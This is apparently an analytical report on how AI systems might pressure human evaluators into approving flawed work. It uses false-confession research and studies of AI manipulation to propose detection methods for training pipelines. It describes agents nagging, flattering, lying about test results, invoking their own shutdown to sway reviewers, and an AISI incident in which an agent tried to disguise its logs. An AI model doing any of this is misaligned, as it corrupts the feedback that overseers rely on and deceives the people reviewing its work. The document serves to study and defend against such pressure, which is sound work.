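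American law has a further safeguard that does not depend on proving coercion. In *Smith v. United States* (1954), the government accused the owner of a racing-news service of evading income tax, relying on his signed statement of what he had owned at the start of the period in question. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the general rule that nobody may be convicted on an uncorroborated confession, and applied it to this partial admission. It reasoned that an accused person may be unable to prove that the police coerced him, and that even without coercion his words may reflect "the strain and confusion attending his predicament". It added that some people confess falsely of their own accord, and that the average juror has no experience of any of this.

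In *Opper v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the supporting evidence must back up the essential facts of the admission well enough for a jury to infer that they are true, but need not prove the crime by itself. Smith's old tax returns showed that he had earned little before the period in question, which made it believable that he had started with few assets.

A developer could adopt a similar rule for approvals that authorize something serious, requiring some independent sign that the work is sound, such as a passing test, whether or not anyone had noticed pressure. The Court also warned that the restrictions should go no further than the dangers that led to them require, and few developers would want to corroborate every thumbs-up.

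### Three kinds of false confession

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman classified false confessions as voluntary, compliant or internalized. Their scheme is still the standard starting point, and Kassin and colleagues illustrate it with real cases.

People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from police. After Charles Lindbergh's baby son was kidnapped in 1932, about 200 people came forward to confess. Some people who confess this way want fame or punishment, and others cannot tell fantasy from fact. Perhaps the most common motive is to protect the real culprit. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they had done it to protect someone else.

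In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows she is innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation, avoid punishment or gain a reward, which can be as small as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after lengthy interrogations to attacking a woman, then immediately retracted their confessions. Courts convicted them anyway, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

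A suspect who makes an internalized false confession comes to believe it. In 1973 Peter Reilly, who was 18, found his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. He began to doubt his memory, then said, "Well, it really looks like I did it", and finally described cutting her throat. Some researchers prefer to call such confessions "persuaded", because the belief often fades soon afterward. But two of the six people wrongly convicted of a murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, still had vivid "memories" of the crime when DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later.

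Evaluators could err in ways similar to people who confess falsely. A rater who approves everything to finish early and a reviewer who passes a bad change to help a friend both resemble voluntary confessors. The AI did nothing to cause these approvals, so they are not pressured feedback, and searching its messages would not reveal them. A compliant evaluator knows that a patch is faulty but approves it at the AI's sixth request to make the requests stop. If someone asked her privately the next day, she would probably say the patch was faulty.

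The internalizing evaluator is harder to detect. Suppose she remembers seeing a test fail, but the agent keeps insisting that she misread the log until she doubts herself and approves the patch. If someone asked her again the next day, she would sincerely repeat her approval and perhaps give reasons for it. Asking twice can expose an evaluator who only complied, but one who has come to believe something false may just repeat it. A flattered evaluator may not fit any of the three types, because she may never have had a poor opinion of the work for the flattery to overcome.

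### The computer-crash experiment

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, were the first to produce false confessions in a laboratory. They told 79 college students that the study was about reaction times. Each student typed characters that another person read aloud, either slowly or quickly. The experimenter warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The researchers had programmed the computer to crash anyway, and when it did, the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key.

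All the students were innocent and at first denied hitting the key. The person reading the characters, who was secretly working with the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student hit it or that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter wrote out a confession and asked the student to sign it.

Overall, 69% signed. The rate ranged from 35% among students who had typed slowly and faced no witness to 100% among those who had typed fast and faced the false witness. Across both speeds, the false witness raised the rate from 48% to 94%. About 28% of students later spoke as if they really had pressed the key when talking to someone who seemed to have no part in the study. When the experimenter asked students to reconstruct the event, 9% invented details of how they had done it. Both were more common among students who had typed fast and faced the witness than among those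 who had typed slowly without one.

The design has two weaknesses as a model of criminal interrogation. Anyone typing fast might hit the wrong key without noticing, whereas few people are unsure whether they have committed murder. And because no participant was guilty, the experiment could not show how the same tactics affect true confessions.

The first weakness matters less for evaluators, because a reviewer who has skimmed a long patch is often as unsure about it as those students were about the key. But the false witness deceived the students as well as pressuring them, so the jump from 48% to 94% is better evidence of what an AI system could achieve by lying about test results than by nagging. The accusation alone was enough to make many students confess. PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* describes a later version of the experiment in which about a quarter of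 innocent participants confessed without hearing any false evidence.

That later study, by Jennifer Perillo and Kassin, also tested a bluff, in which the interrogator mentions evidence that could settle the question, such as a recording that nobody has checked yet, without saying what it shows. The bluff led more innocent people to confess, even though it should worry only the guilty. Kassin and colleagues think this is because an innocent person under stress takes it as a promise that the truth will come out later. An AI agent could have the same effect by telling an evaluator that automatic tests or a second reviewer will catch any mistakes, so that she feels comfortable approving doubtful work. However, another research team tested a bluff about camera footage and found no effect on confessions.

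### The cheating experiment

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment in which participants would know whether they were guilty. Each of 330 undergraduates worked on logic problems with a partner who was secretly on the research team. The two could work together on some problems but had to solve others alone. In half the sessions, the partner asked for help on one of the individual problems, and most students gave her an answer. In the other half she did not ask, so the student stayed innocent.

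The experimenter did not know which had happened. He came back, said the two had given the same wrong answer, and accused the student of sharing it. He added that the professor in charge was upset and might consider it cheating, then asked the student to sign a confession. If the student refused, he repeated the script up to three more times.

Some students heard only this. Others also heard minimization, in which the interrogator makes the offense sound less serious. The experimenter expressed sympathy, offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was", and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. The experimenter offered a third group a deal. If they signed, the matter would probably end quickly, and they would only have to return for another session without extra credit. If they refused, the experimenter would call in the professor, who would handle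 it as he saw fit. A fourth group got both tactics.

| Interrogation | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation alone | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| With a deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| With minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| With both tactics | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

Diagnosticity is the second column divided by the third. Without tactics, a guilty student was almost eight times as likely to confess as an innocent one. With both tactics, a guilty student was only twice as likely to confess, so diagnosticity fell by 74%.

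The tactics nearly doubled the number of true confessions, but counting only those overstates their value, because the tactics also added almost as many false ones. Suppose an interrogator questions 100 guilty and 100 innocent students. He would get 46 true confessions and 6 false ones with no tactic, and 87 true and 43 false with both. Of the 78 extra confessions, 41 are true and 37 are false, so an extra confession is barely more likely to be true than false. The extra confessions come mainly from people who respond to pressure, and both groups include many such people. Nobody can tell the extra confessions from the original 52, so every confession becomes weaker evidence of guilt.

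Pressure could affect approvals in the same way. If an agent presses evaluators about good and bad work alike, they will approve more of its good work too, and its developer may see the rising approval rate as progress. An observer can learn more from a refusal made under pressure than from one made without it, because few of the guilty students held out against both tactics.

The exact ratios are uncertain because the groups were small. Each group of innocent students had only about 37 members, so the 6% who confessed without any tactic were two people. One more confession would have reduced the first ratio to between five and six. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between the tactics' effects on innocent and guilty students. Diagnosticity fell because confession rates rose by similar amounts in both groups, but the rate among innocent students started much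 lower.

Russano and colleagues also left out 18 students who had not done what their condition required, most of whom had refused to help the partner. Leaving them out could make the guilty group more compliant than the innocent one, and compliant people may sign a confession more readily. They report that including these students did not change the pattern.

The students were often unaware of the tactics' effect on them. After the experiment, they rated how much pressure they had felt from 0 to 10. Minimization raised the average rating from 3.45 to 5.24 among innocent students but did not significantly change it among guilty ones. The deal had no significant effect on either group's ratings. An evaluator may therefore honestly say that she felt no pressure even though it affected her feedback.

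Neither tactic sounds especially harsh, and minimization consists mostly of kind words. In another experiment with the ALT key, participants who heard that it was just an accident were more than four times as likely to confess falsely as those who heard that they had ruined the project. The equivalent from an AI system would be a message such as "Don't worry, this is only a draft, and you can always undo it later." A developer who screened only for threats and hostile language would miss this pressure.

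### Accusing people and asking them questions

One experiment with a few hundred students is weak evidence, but many others have followed. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2012) combined the early ones in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, and Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) updated that review under the same title with 29 experiments. Both reviews compare three ways of questioning a suspect.

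An accusatorial interrogator assumes the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. The best-known version is the Reid technique, which American police widely use. The interrogator isolates the suspect, rejects her denials and claims to have strong evidence against her, then offers sympathetic excuses for the crime. An information-gathering interviewer tries to learn what happened by building rapport, asking for a full account and comparing it with the evidence. Britain developed a version called PEACE after several notorious wrongful convictions, and other countries have adopted it. In the control condition, direct questioning, the experimenter just asks the person whether she did it or whether she will sign a confession.

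In the 2024 review, the odds of a false confession were 3.03 times as high under accusatorial methods as under direct questioning, and 4.41 times as high as under information-gathering. The odds of a true confession were 2.43 times as high under information-gathering as under direct questioning. Under accusatorial methods they were 1.33 times as high as under direct questioning, a difference that was not statistically significant.

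To see what these ratios mean, suppose direct questioning gets confessions from 50% of guilty people and 10% of innocent ones. Accusatorial methods would then get confessions from about 57% of the guilty and 25% of the innocent, and information-gathering methods from about 71% and 7%. Diagnosticity would be 5 for direct questioning, 2.3 for accusatorial methods and about 10 for information-gathering. The drop from 10% to 7% could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that interviewers must accept more false confessions to get more true ones.

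The first review found that accusatorial methods significantly increased both true and false confessions, a finding that Schell-Leugers (2026) still cites in a paper on police interviews. With more than twice as many experiments, the estimated increase in false confessions is smaller, and the increase in true confessions is now so small that it may not exist. In one experiment, guilty participants confessed less often when the interrogator falsely claimed to have an eyewitness.

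Catlin and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies showing more false confessions under accusatorial methods than studies showing no effect, so the factor of 3.03 may be too high. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the comparison of individual tactics gave contradictory answers. In one experiment, interrogators made moral arguments and stressed the suffering that the cheating had caused, an approach that resembles a distress appeal. This did not significantly change how often people confessed.

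An agent's designers can distinguish between an agent that treats a doubtful evaluator's objection as an obstacle and one that asks what worries her, shows her the relevant evidence and lets her decide. The experiments suggest that the second agent need not lose many deserved approvals, but they studied suspects, so applying them to evaluators is an inference. Rapport can also become manipulative. Catlin and colleagues note that an interviewer who falsely convinces a suspect that he is on her side is using a form of minimization.

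### Details that came from the interrogator

A false confession can contain accurate details of the crime. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the confessions of 40 people whom DNA tests later cleared, and found that all but two included specific facts that an innocent person could hardly have known. The most likely source was usually the police, who can reveal such facts through leading questions, photographs or a visit to the scene. Researchers call this contamination. An officer may reveal facts without noticing, and then honestly testify that the suspect knew things only the killer could know.

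An evaluator's reasons can be contaminated in the same way. Suppose a coding agent writes that its patch handles empty files and fixes a timing error in the queue, and a tired reviewer approves it with the comment "Handles empty files, fixes the queue timing." Anyone who reads only the comment will think she checked both points. A developer who rewards detailed explanations, or treats them as a sign of care, would give this approval extra credit for repeating the agent's claims. Details are better evidence when they did not come from the agent, as when the reviewer finds a fault herself.

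Confessions also contaminate other evidence. In experiments, fingerprint and DNA examiners were more likely to report a match if they knew that the suspect had confessed. Investigators may also stop following other leads. The prosecution can then appear to have several independent pieces of evidence even though the confession has influenced all of them. This undermines the corroboration rule, so Kassin and colleagues recommend keeping confessions from forensic examiners and other witnesses. A code reviewer who learns that a colleague has already approved a patch may be biased in the same way.

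### Do the results apply outside the laboratory?

The best-known American interrogation manual claims that its methods persuade guilty suspects to confess without compelling innocent ones to. Russano and colleagues wrote in 2005 that its authors had offered no scientific data for this claim. More recently, the Forensic Panel's *Study of False Confession Research Reveals Critical Gaps That Mislead Courts* (2025) announced a review in a forensic journal arguing that experiments on false confessions fail to reproduce a real interrogation for a major crime. According to the announcement, this failure obscures some false confessions and helps guilty people pass as wrongfully convicted.

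The critics are right that the experiments differ greatly from a murder inquiry. Most participants were college students, and the worst they faced was an angry professor. Russano and colleagues expected confession rates to be lower in real life, where confessing has far worse consequences. In one experiment, police officers questioned 120 innocent men and none confessed, although the officers used evidence, rapport or direct questions rather than the full accusatorial method. Independence is also a fair concern, because Meissner co-wrote the cheating study, both meta-analyses and the 2025 review.

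Researchers have some answers to this. Students show physical signs of real stress during these interrogations, and many do not feel free to leave. When one team threatened participants with legal consequences instead of academic ones, it found a similar pattern. Police have used the same tactics in real cases. Marty Tankleff, who was 17, confessed to attacking his parents after a detective falsely told him that his father had woken from a coma and named him. The courts took 18 years to clear him.

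Real false confessions also tend to follow long interrogations, which no student in these experiments experiences. In a set of 125 proven cases, the 47 interrogations whose length researchers could establish averaged 16.3 hours. American investigators estimate that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours. Exhaustion probably explains part of the difference. In a version of the ALT-key experiment that kept some participants awake all night, those who felt very sleepy had 4.5 times the odds of signing.

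These low-stakes experiments may represent AI evaluators better than they represent prisoners, because a student who signs a form to end an awkward conversation is more like a paid rater at the end of a shift than like a murder suspect. A bigger difference is the source of the pressure, which in the experiments was a person in the same small room who claimed to speak for a professor. An AI system has no such authority over most evaluators, who can usually close the chat window. No one seems to have repeated the cheating experiment with an AI as the interrogator, so its percentages should not be used as estimates for evaluators.

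The experiments also cannot measure how common false confessions are. According to Kassin and colleagues, false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of the Innocence Project's DNA exonerations in the United States. In a broader American registry of more than 3,600 exonerations, 13% of the wrongly convicted had confessed. A new European registry has 136 cases, and 37% of them involved false confessions. These figures cover only known wrongful convictions, so they leave out innocent people whom police released before trial or who were never cleared. They also don't measure what share of all confessions are false.

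The share of confessions that are true depends on whom the police question as well as how. With a diagnosticity of 2, a confession is right about 95% of the time if nine in ten suspects are guilty, but only two-thirds of the time if half of them are. Police can rarely find out what proportion of suspects are guilty, but a developer can often estimate the equivalent figure for its system's work, at least where it can test that work, by checking a random sample of submissions before any evaluator sees them.

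## Can evaluators or later readers tell that a judgment was pressured, and disregard it?

People can often tell when they or someone else has been pressured. They are much worse at judging how much the pressure changed a decision, and at ignoring a pressured judgment once they know about it. Most of the evidence on ignoring such judgments comes from studies of mock jurors, which nobody seems to have repeated with people who review AI feedback. It still suggests that a developer should remove or reweight pressured feedback before anyone sees it, rather than rely on people to discount it afterward.

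### Fifty analysts explain their decisions

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether experts notice an AI agent's influence on their work. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates an action's effect, each worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that had subsidized an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it.

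They faced four choices along the way, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

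On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were about 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

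The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this exploratory result holds up, an agent can influence a conclusion without arguing for it.

Afterward the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the agent had been told which side to take. Those who followed it every time were as confident as the rest.

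### Honest advice, and what it implies about pressure

The agent did not pressure the analysts. It gave reasons about the merits of each option, and both options were sound, so an analyst who followed it made no mistake. Deferring to it was also generally sensible. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The agent's one fault was that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

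The analysts in this study mostly left the agent's messages out of their explanations. If a developer had asked them to write down why they approved a piece of work, and flagged the approvals whose reasons mentioned the messages, that rule would have missed 85% of cases. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

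There is an innocent explanation for why some analysts did not mention the influence. Someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for that choice, and may not think to say who suggested it. If the argument convinced her, it is now her own reason too. Herdağdelen and colleagues allow that the analysts may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along. The study therefore shows that written reasons do not reveal influence, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators would hide or overlook pressure if asked about it directly.

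The setting also limits how far the result applies. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, there was only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the agent was often supplying an opinion rather than changing one. An evaluator who has already rejected a patch, by contrast, has formed an opinion that the agent would have to change.

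Threats and repeated demands are easier to notice than one-sided advice. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, knew that an agent was attacking him. But people who notice pressure may not know how it affected their judgment. A reviewer who approves a patch at the sixth request may remember all six and still believe that she would have approved it anyway. She can't check that belief, because neither she nor the developer can observe what she would have done without the messages.

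Flattery and covert manipulation are harder to notice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, some had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some had that instruction and also used established influence tactics. The two kinds with the hidden instruction raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called one of them helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one.

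The people in that experiment were somewhat less pleased with bad advisers, so their ratings gave some information about the quality of the advice. But a developer who looked only at whether users called an adviser helpful could hardly have told the good advisers from the bad ones.

Evaluators should have an easy way to report that an agent pressured them. Such a report is useful to the developer because an evaluator has little reason to invent it. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence, so the developer shouldn't assume that everyone who stays silent was free from influence.

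### Jurors who said they had ignored a confession

A later reader seems better placed than the evaluator to recognize a pressured judgment and disregard it. A supervisor who reviews the log, or an engineer who chooses the training data, was not the target of the agent's messages and can consider them calmly. Mock jurors are in a similar position when they read about a confession someone else made under pressure.

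In *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, Kassin and Sukel (1997) had psychology students read the transcript of a murder trial. The defendant confessed after a high-pressure interrogation in some versions, after a low-pressure one in others, and not at all in a control version. The judge either admitted the confession or ruled it inadmissible.

The high-pressure confession made the students more likely to convict, even when they saw it as coerced, when the judge had struck it from the record, and when they said it had not influenced them at all. This happened although they recognized the confession as less voluntary, remembered the judge's ruling correctly, and said the confession had influenced them less.

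These jurors did not know they were using the confession. They could defend giving it some weight, since even confessions made under the heaviest pressure were some evidence of guilt in the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues. But a reader who believes she has ignored a pressured approval can't say how much weight she gave it, so nobody can correct for its influence.

Judges do only somewhat better. Wallace and Kassin (2012), in *Harmless Error Analysis*, gave 132 judges from three US states a summary of a murder case. The judges recognized a high-pressure confession as coerced, but it still made them more likely to convict when there was little other evidence. They did set it aside when the researchers explicitly asked them whether admitting it had been a harmless error, meaning a mistake at trial that would not have changed the verdict. This suggests that a trained reader does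 better when answering a specific question about the remaining evidence ("Would the tests alone justify this approval?") than when she has only a general duty to be careful.

Instructions to disregard evidence have a mixed record more generally. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* and found that such instructions did not eliminate the evidence's effect, though jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling. In an experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), mock jurors largely ignored a wiretapped confession when the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out, but used it when he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally.

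Reviewers may thus cooperate more when a developer explains why an approval is unreliable than when it cites a policy. But if the aim is to deter pressure, reviewers may have to ignore approvals they believe are correct, like the jurors with the illegal wiretap, and people seem to find this hardest.

### The camera that shows only the suspect

The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues at Ohio University have shown that when people watch a recorded interrogation to judge whether it was fair, their judgment depends on where the camera points. Police usually place the camera behind the interrogator, facing the suspect.

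In *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001) used two cameras at once to film a re-enactment of a disputed interrogation. One showed the suspect from the front, with only the back of the detective's head and a shoulder in view. The other showed both men equally from the side. Sixty-three students watched one of the recordings and decided whether the confession was voluntary. The researchers had told about half of them that they would have to explain their decision to a local judge, and had scheduled the meeting.

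| Share who judged the confession voluntary | Camera on the suspect | Camera on both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their answers to stay confidential | 76% | 43% |
| Expected to explain themselves to a judge | 73% | 41% |

The words and events were the same in both recordings. Students who expected to meet the judge worked harder, citing an average of 4.33 aspects of the recording as important, compared with 2.77 for the others, and connecting them in more complex ways. But the camera's effect was as large as before. With so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but the same team found similar results in other work. Neither warning people about the bias nor letting them deliberate removed it. In a simulated trial of about three hours, with other evidence and non-student adults, switching from the equal view to the view of the suspect raised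 the conviction rate from 15% to 31%. Instructions from the judge made no significant difference.

Lassiter and colleagues attribute the bias to a general tendency to see the most visible person as the cause of what happens. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three further experiments that tested whether the bias begins in perception rather than reasoning by manipulating how viewers perceived the recording. If it does, that would explain why thinking harder doesn't correct it, since even a careful viewer would be reasoning from a distorted impression.

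### Logs that leave out the pressure

The log of an AI agent's work can also make an approval look like the human's decision alone. Suppose an entry reads "Approved, 23:40", followed by the agent's summary of what the patch does. The reader can see that a person approved the patch, but not that the same person had refused five times that evening, or that the agent had said it would be shut down after another refusal. A log that keeps only the agent's summary is worse, because the agent chooses what to include and may hide what it did, as the agent in the AISI incident tried to do.

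The parallel is imperfect. Lassiter's team found that people who read a transcript or heard an audio recording judged the confession much as people who saw the equal view did, but those transcripts contained both sides of the conversation. The log in the example is also text, but it is misleading because of what it omits, which is a simpler problem than a perceptual bias and easier to fix.

Lassiter and colleagues recommend filming both parties equally, as New Zealand's police decided to do in the early 1990s. They also suggest that filming from the suspect's point of view may be best, because it shows most clearly what the suspect faced. A comparable log would preserve the exchange as the evaluator experienced it, including every message in order, the times, and her earlier refusals.

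A complete log of the conversation exposes a later reader to the same messages that may have worn down the evaluator. If the agent insisted that a failing test was irrelevant, the reader will have that claim in mind when she looks at the code. A developer can avoid this by having one person check the conversation only for pressure and another judge the work without seeing the conversation.

### Training and expertise

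A developer might hire experts or train people to look for influence that ordinary evaluators miss, but experience doesn't seem to be enough. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far Herdağdelen's analysts followed the agent. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

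Professionals who deal with confessions are no exception. The criminal justice blog Grits for Breakfast (2007) describes an experiment in which 21 judges and 24 law-enforcement officers showed the same camera bias as other viewers. Kassin concludes in the research review *Confession Evidence* that police with special training are no better than laypeople at telling whether a suspect is lying. Lassiter and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who learned from police training videos were worse at detecting lies than untrained people, but more confident.

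Expertise does help people check an AI's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with different levels of data-science expertise took a company's hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even when that meant finishing less.

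This is more consistent with Herdağdelen's result than it first appears. In that study both options were defensible, so the expert analysts had no error to catch. Experts seem better at finding faults in the work than at noticing when they are being influenced. A developer who wants fewer pressured approvals should therefore choose evaluators who can check the work, and shouldn't expect a course on manipulation to make them good at telling when their own judgment has been swayed.

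### Written reasons

Requiring evaluators to explain their judgments may not protect against pressure. Lassiter's students were no less biased when they expected to explain theirs, and reasons written after the conversation may only repeat the agent's claims.

Reasons written before the pressure are more promising. In 77% of the decisions in Herdağdelen's study, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or present the best argument for each option. If an evaluator records a provisional rating before the agent speaks, the developer can compare it with her final one. A difference would show that something in the conversation changed her mind, but not whether it was a good argument or a plea.

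### A juror's verdict and a program's weight

The best reason to think that the findings on jurors need not apply to AI training is that software can discount a record exactly. Jurors must reach a verdict after hearing the confession, and they can't unhear it. A training pipeline can drop a record before training the reward model, or give it exactly half weight.

Somebody still has to decide which records to discount and by how much. If a reviewer reads each conversation and sets the weight by instinct, the software will apply her bias. The size of the discount should come from comparing groups of judgments. In Herdağdelen's study, no single analyst's account revealed the agent's influence, but it was unmistakable when the researchers compared people whose agents had taken opposite sides.

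*An Empirical Method for Harmless Error* (2015) proposes something similar for the courts. Judges who must decide whether an error changed a verdict have to guess how a trial without it would have ended, and they have usually seen the tainted evidence themselves. The paper suggests randomly assigning mock jurors to see the case with or without the error, then comparing the two groups' verdicts. A pilot did this for three real cases with 489 people. Such a test is too slow to run for every disputed approval, but a developer could use it to set a rule for thousands of similar approvals.

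The comparison group has to be free of the same influence. In Herdağdelen's study, an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If every evaluator had talked to that agent, most would probably have agreed with one another, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the study as a question about human oversight largely because people assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions.

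Timing also matters, because correcting the database later does not undo the impression that an approval or a high satisfaction score has already made. The developer can discount ratings before training on them or reporting totals. When a single approval lets an agent act, there is nothing to average, and a person will often have to make the final decision. The system can hide the first approval from that person until she has recorded her own judgment of the work.

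## How could a training pipeline detect pressured feedback?

A pipeline could catch much of the blatant pressure on evaluators by scanning their conversations with the AI system. Telling whether the pressure worked is harder, because manipulative wording is a poor predictor of how far people's opinions move. So a developer also has to look at what the evaluator did and compare her judgment with judgments people made without seeing the system's messages.

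### What to record

A dataset that holds only a prompt, two answers and the winner is useless for this purpose. For each judgment, the developer would need the full exchange with the evaluator, with times and her earlier refusals, and also:

- any messages that the system sent her outside the review tool
- any items she skipped and provisional scores she gave
- the version of the work she saw at each decision, with the test results available at that moment
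- who else could have judged the work, and whether she could pass it to them
- any other accounts or agents that supported the request, and who controls them

When a refusal turns into an approval, the versions show whether the agent fixed the fault in between or only kept asking, which would be suspicious. The agent should also be unable to edit these records, since the one in the AISI incident tried to disguise its own records.

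### Transcript tests

The usual tool for reading transcripts is a classifier, which today is often a language model with written definitions and examples of what to look for. Here it would look for urgency that nothing in the records supports, repeated requests after a refusal, appeals to the system's own suffering, and praise of the evaluator. (Several of these have counterparts in the law of undue influence.)

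*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for eight "manipulative cues", including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. On clear examples labeled by outside experts, it was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the cues. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. That set contained no replies that were obviously free of manipulation, so the figure understates how well the classifier would do on everyday conversations. The eight cues also leave out flattery and plain repetition, which a developer would have to add.

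A smaller test had much worse results. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, wanted to warn people during a chat whenever an AI adviser used one of 17 manipulative tactics. Two of the researchers labeled 100 of the adviser's replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.352 to 0.486 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model working from the text alone agreed with them at 0.010 to 0.106, hardly better than chance. One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that Smith's group deliberately made its adviser subtle after people in a pilot saw through a cruder one.

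The team gave up on the classifier and took its labels from the adviser's own plan. Before each reply, the adviser had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface showed that choice to the user. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw no labels moved an average of 15.3 points toward the adviser's hidden aim on a 100-point scale, while those who saw labels moved 3.3. Correct labels therefore helped, but the experiment does not show that software can produce them from the text.

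A developer is better placed than an outsider to detect pressured feedback because it can often read an agent's private reasoning. But that reasoning may not reveal the pressure. Smith's adviser was instructed to name its tactic, whereas a system that learned to plead through training may never write down a plan to do so. Mythos 5's reasoning was also full of excuses for what it was doing.

### Does manipulative wording predict influence?

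Akbulut's group ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on public policy, finance or health, then either discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided information cards. The researchers always gave the model a hidden instruction to argue for one side. They also instructed it to use manipulative cues with some participants and, with others, not to deceive.

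The researchers counted the cues in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had been told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had not. But the instruction did not significantly change how often people in these conversations changed their views, signed a petition or gave money. It did affect some measures in finance and health.

Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less movement toward the model's position, while maligning other people or casting doubt on the user's surroundings was correlated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the correlations do not establish cause. A model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective. Still, the study does not support the assumption that the most alarming messages do the most damage.

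Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. The researchers scored every conversation with prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137.

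Asking a model to predict the change itself worked better. Four language models, given the conversation and the person's first rating, made predictions that correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46. Even the best model's predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and average errors ranged from 14 to 17 points. The predictions are too inaccurate to determine whether a particular approval was pressured, but they might help a developer choose which conversations to check first. They also require a rating from before the conversation, which most pipelines don't collect.

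The same gap appears when the audience is an AI. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had three language models rate the amount of persuasive rhetoric, such as flattery, urgency or threats, in explanations written with 41 different techniques. The models' ratings agreed closely (0.94) but had almost no relation to how badly the explanations misled AI judges, so agreement between raters doesn't show that their labels measure the right thing.

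One benchmark, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. It had 13 models hold 13,000 short conversations with a simulated user, and scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies and for the user's resistance. The two scores had a correlation of −0.89, so more manipulation went with less resistance. Emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation of any single strategy, at −0.81.

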